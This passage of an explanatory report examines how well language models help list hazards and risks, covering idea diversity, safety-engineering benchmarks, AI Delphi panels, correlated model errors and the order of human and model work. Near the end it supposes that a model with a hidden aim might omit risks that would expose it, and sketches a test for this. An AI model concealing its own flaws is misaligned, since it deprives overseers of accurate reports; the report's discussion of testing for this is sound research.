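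But GPT-4's ideas were much more alike than the students' ideas. On a measure where 1 means that two texts have essentially the same meaning, pairs of student ideas averaged 0.22 and pairs of GPT-4 ideas averaged 0.41 or more. Terwiesch and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI help improved people's individual stories but made the stories more alike. If the entries on a list of hazards were similar in this way, the list would cover fewer kinds of hazard.

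People produce more ideas when they work separately, so it would be natural to run a model in many separate sessions too. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, this backfired. The researchers measured diversity as 1 minus the average similarity:

| Source of 100 ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students (a pool of 200 ideas) | 0.77 |
| Models from four developers, pooled | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o with random personas | 0.76 |
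| GPT-4o, many ideas per session | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per session | 0.45 |

A new session has no record of earlier suggestions, so it probably tends to return the same likely idea. Giving each session a different persona, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, nearly removed the gap. Telling the model to make its ideas bolder made them more alike, and many of the resulting products were scented.

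The pool from four developers combined GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro 2.0, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. It was only slightly more diverse than the best of them alone, so its main advantage may be protection against choosing a poor model. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, scored 0.50 and suggested many desk organisers.

Researchers disagree about how serious the lack of variety in language models' answers is in general. Jiang and colleagues' *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that when 25 models wrote a metaphor about time, their answers formed just two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the test with 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026). About 80% of the responses compared time to a river, and the rest were spread across many rare answers. They also pointed out that answers to the same question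 look alike even when they express different ideas, and that the original study had no human answers for comparison. They concluded that the evidence hadn't settled whether models are as varied as people.

In October 2026, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues compared language models' answers with people's in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They gave 390 prompts in 13 languages to 23 open-weight models, including versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Mistral. Average similarity was 0.86 between answers from the same model, 0.75 between answers from two different models, and 0.66 between answers from two different people. The models and people answered the same prompts, so the prompts can't explain the gap. Each prompt had only about three human answers, but these were less similar than repeated answers from one model in all 13 languages, and less similar than answers from different models in 12.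 Switching models therefore adds variety, but less than adding a person does.

### Hazard analysis with worked answers

Tests in safety engineering are closer to finding AI risks. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) compared nine models with certified engineers on situations where a car accelerates or applies force unintentionally. The models had to describe the hazard, name the people at risk and rate the danger under the car industry's safety standard.

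When the prompt included worked examples, every model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk. Wu and colleagues say the models' hazard descriptions are often plausible. But no model scored above 0.20 for matching the engineers' account of how the situation leads to harm, so a plausible description may still give the wrong cause.

The models' ratings were weak too. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.26 out of 1 for assigning the right safety level, on a measure that counts rare levels as much as common ones. Telling the models to write out their reasoning first raised the share of dangerous cases they placed in the lowest category, which requires no special safety measures, from 15% to 41%. A company should therefore be especially reluctant to let a model decide which entries to drop.

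All the cases involved the same malfunction, unintended acceleration, and the prompt named it, so the test can't show whether a model would have identified it without being told.

Earlier results, reviewed by Siddique (2026) in *The Competence Shadow*, also suggest that models are useful but unreliable. In one study, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 listed. In another, between 19% and 37% of the hazard scenarios from four leading models made sense.

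### Who writes first?

Siddique is mainly concerned with how a model's list of hazards affects the engineer who reads it. The list influences which kinds of failure seem relevant, checking it leaves less time to look for other hazards, and the engineer may doubt a hazard that isn't on it. Managers may also cut the time for analysis because the model finished so quickly. Siddique argues that these effects multiply.

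An invented example shows how much the order could matter. Suppose an engineer working alone finds half of all hazards. Suppose also that once the engineer has read the model's list, each of the first three effects cuts by 30% the engineer's chance of finding a hazard the model missed. The engineer then finds 0.5 × 0.7³, or about 17%, of the hazards the model missed.

| Procedure | Coverage if the model finds 50% | Coverage if the model finds 20% |
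|---|---|---|
| Engineer works without a model | 50% | 50% |
| Engineer and model work separately, then merge lists | 75% | 60% |
| Engineer reads the model's list first | 59% | 34% |

If the engineer reads the weaker model's list before writing their own, the company is worse off than with no model, but the same model helps if the engineer writes first. These figures assume that the engineer and the model find hazards independently. Siddique's argument is theoretical, and nobody has measured the size of the effect in hazard analysis. Siddique estimates that engineers who review AI output spend 60% to 70% of their effort checking it, but this is a judgement based on research into other kinds of automation.

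*Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) reports an October 2025 experiment in which people refined an idea with a chatbot. Their ideas became more diverse when the chatbot asked questions, and less diverse when it made suggestions or led the work. The facilitator of a risk workshop could therefore set the model to ask questions such as "What happens if the customer is in hospital?" and let the participants answer.

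### Models on Delphi panels

A model can also join a Delphi panel as an extra expert. *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (Speed and Metwally, August 2025) tested this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model first answered questions from six published expert agreements on subjects such as concussion and back pain, and reached the same conclusion 95% of the time. It and six clinicians then answered 20 questions about insomnia, and it agreed with the direction of the experts' answers on 95% of them. Finally, it answered alongside panels of six senior experts on endurance and strength training.

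The first result is less impressive than it looks because the model's training data may have included the agreements. The researchers told the model to use only sources available before each agreement, but that instruction can't remove what it learned in training. Both researchers were also working at Google when they tested Google's model.

Even if the 95% figure is right, it measures agreement with the experts. A panellist who nearly always agrees with them can help to check or explain their views, but may add few risks that they missed. On strength training, Gemini differed from the experts on four of 159 items, and Speed and Metwally attribute all four differences to practical judgement that the research literature doesn't contain.

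In *(Ψ) PSI-DELPHI*, a December 2025 report from Kent State University, Khan and Prithula replaced the whole panel with language models. Gemini 3 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and DeepSeek v3 scored from 5 to 10 how strongly education rules should protect six things, from students to institutions. Each model then received the others' anonymized scores and reasons and could revise its own.

The published first-round scores show the three models ranking the six things in the same order, apart from one tie. But one model's scores seem to be in the wrong columns. Its reason in the row for truthful knowledge is about society, for instance, and its second-round explanations refer to different starting scores:

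| What to protect | First score, as published | First score, according to the model's explanations | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Truthful knowledge | 9 | 8 | 9.5 |
| Society | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Data | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Teaching and assessment | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Institutions | 5 | 7 | 5.5 |

If the explanations are right, the models disagreed more at first than the report shows, and the panel received an average of 5.5 for institutions instead of about 6.2. The model with the misplaced scores changed five of its six answers and then matched another panellist on all but one, where they differed by half a point. The near-perfect agreement may therefore be partly the result of a clerical error.

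People also move towards averages, as the earlier Delphi experiments showed, and there is no correct answer to check these scores against. Khan and Prithula recommend such panels only for early work that human experts then check, and they note that models lack experience of real classrooms.

The same limit applies to simulated stakeholders in the Cindynic approach. If an analyst asks a model to play the company's engineers, its answers may suggest that engineers care about test scores, but they can't show that these particular engineers still believe the payment limit is $50. The analyst could use the simulation to draft better questions, but would still have to interview the engineers.

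### Ten copies and ten contributors

If ten contributors each have a 10% chance of finding a risk and work independently, the coverage formula gives a 65% chance that at least one of them finds it. If they always give the same answer, the chance is only 10%, the same as for a single contributor.

Suppose a language model has an independent 10% chance of naming a certain risk in each new session. Ten sessions then have a 65% chance of finding it, the same as ten people who each have an independent 10% chance. If the model instead names one risk in ten every time and never names the other nine, its average success rate in one session is still 10%, but more sessions find nothing new. Copies of a language model usually fall between these cases, because the same prompt can produce different answers.

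Language models seem to miss some risks that more runs would find and others that more runs would not. In Fröhling and colleagues' study, extra runs added new entries at first but few after about 20 runs. Terwiesch and colleagues found that 1,000 ideas from GPT-4o came closer to the students' ideas than 100 did, with no sign of levelling off. Some student ideas, however, remained far from anything the model produced.

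Related language models can make the same mistakes, and so can models from rival developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of two different kinds of AI grader were also correlated.

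The results are a reason to discount agreement between models, although they come from multiple-choice questions rather than risk lists. If five copies of one model all rate a risk as low, a company should count that as roughly one opinion. Five models from different developers probably count as more than one opinion but fewer than five. Estimating the number requires testing the models on cases where the answer is known.

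### Merging and summarising

The assistant role looks safer because people still supply the ideas. It also helps when a panel writes more comments than any member can easily read, as the 272 experts in the MIT study did.

A model can do some of this sorting well. Fröhling and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 mini's classification of 75 consequences with the majority view of three researchers, and the model correctly labelled all 25 that the researchers considered risks. Merging was less thorough, as three of the 21 representative risks for the companion chatbot still describe worsening mental health that puts pressure on health services. The count of distinct risks is therefore too high.

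Leftover duplicates waste a little time, but merging too much is worse because, as in an NGT session, it can hide a hazard that needs its own safeguard. When a human facilitator merges too much, people in the room may notice and object, but a language model's tidy summary of a thousand comments may go unchecked.

The model should propose merges, with the original wordings listed under each one, and a person should approve the merges. The facilitator could also ask two models to merge the list separately, then review only the entries where their results differ.

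### Asking AI about the risks of AI

These weaknesses matter more when the group is discussing AI itself. Developers train models on much of the same public text, which includes lists of AI risks. A model can repeat those lists fluently, and three models that all mention job losses may have learned about them from the same reports. If a company estimates how many risks are missing by comparing a model's list with a published catalogue, the large overlap would make the estimate too low.

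A model may also favour its own output, or that of related models. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. The effect isn't always large. Wu and colleagues checked whether their judge, Qwen3.6-Max, favoured other Qwen models, and found that its scores matched those of human experts about as well as GPT-5.5's did. But a company that uses one model to write a risk list, merge it and judge whether it is complete has no independent check at any stage.

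Questions about the model itself are harder still. Its answer may describe AI systems in general, or earlier models covered in its training data, which would help little in finding a flaw that arose during its own training. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) proposes a language-model tool for hazard analysis that also analyses itself. This could find ordinary weaknesses, such as a missing step, but a blind spot that affects the tool's analysis of other systems would probably affect its self-analysis too.

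A model with a hidden aim might also leave out the risks that would expose it. None of the experiments described here tests for this, but researchers could do so by training a model to have a known flaw and checking whether it lists that flaw less often than a similar model without it. Until someone runs such a test, a model's failure to mention a danger it poses is very weak evidence that the danger is absent.

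### Using them anyway

Models are still worth using for listing risks, even if 38 of 40 suggestions are useless, because reading them all takes only a few minutes. The company with the bill-paying agent has no specialist in assisted dying, child development or maritime law, and a model can at least suggest where such specialists might see problems. GPT-4.1 mini was also a small, cheap model. In the same exercise, GPT-5 produced about 50% more consequences, but environmental ones were just as underrepresented.

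The most important safeguard is the order of work. Employees write their own lists in silence, as in NGT. Someone else asks models from several developers the same question, varying the personas and asking about each type of harm, including environmental harm. The facilitator waits until both steps are finished, then puts all the entries on the board without showing which came from a model and asks what new risks they bring to mind.

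The facilitator should keep a private record of each entry's source. The company can later use it to see which models found real problems that no employee had listed, and stop paying for those that only repeat the others. If the session involves payment logs or customers' emails, the company could run an open-weight model on its own computers. Fröhling and colleagues found that one such model, Llama 3.3 70B, produced about as many consequences as GPT-4.1 mini.

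Models shouldn't vote on which risks to analyse first, because ten copies could outvote seven employees. They also shouldn't replace the people who would be harmed. The specialist who asked what happens when a child confides in a toy was thinking about a particular child, and a company can find more such cases by inviting a teacher to join the group.
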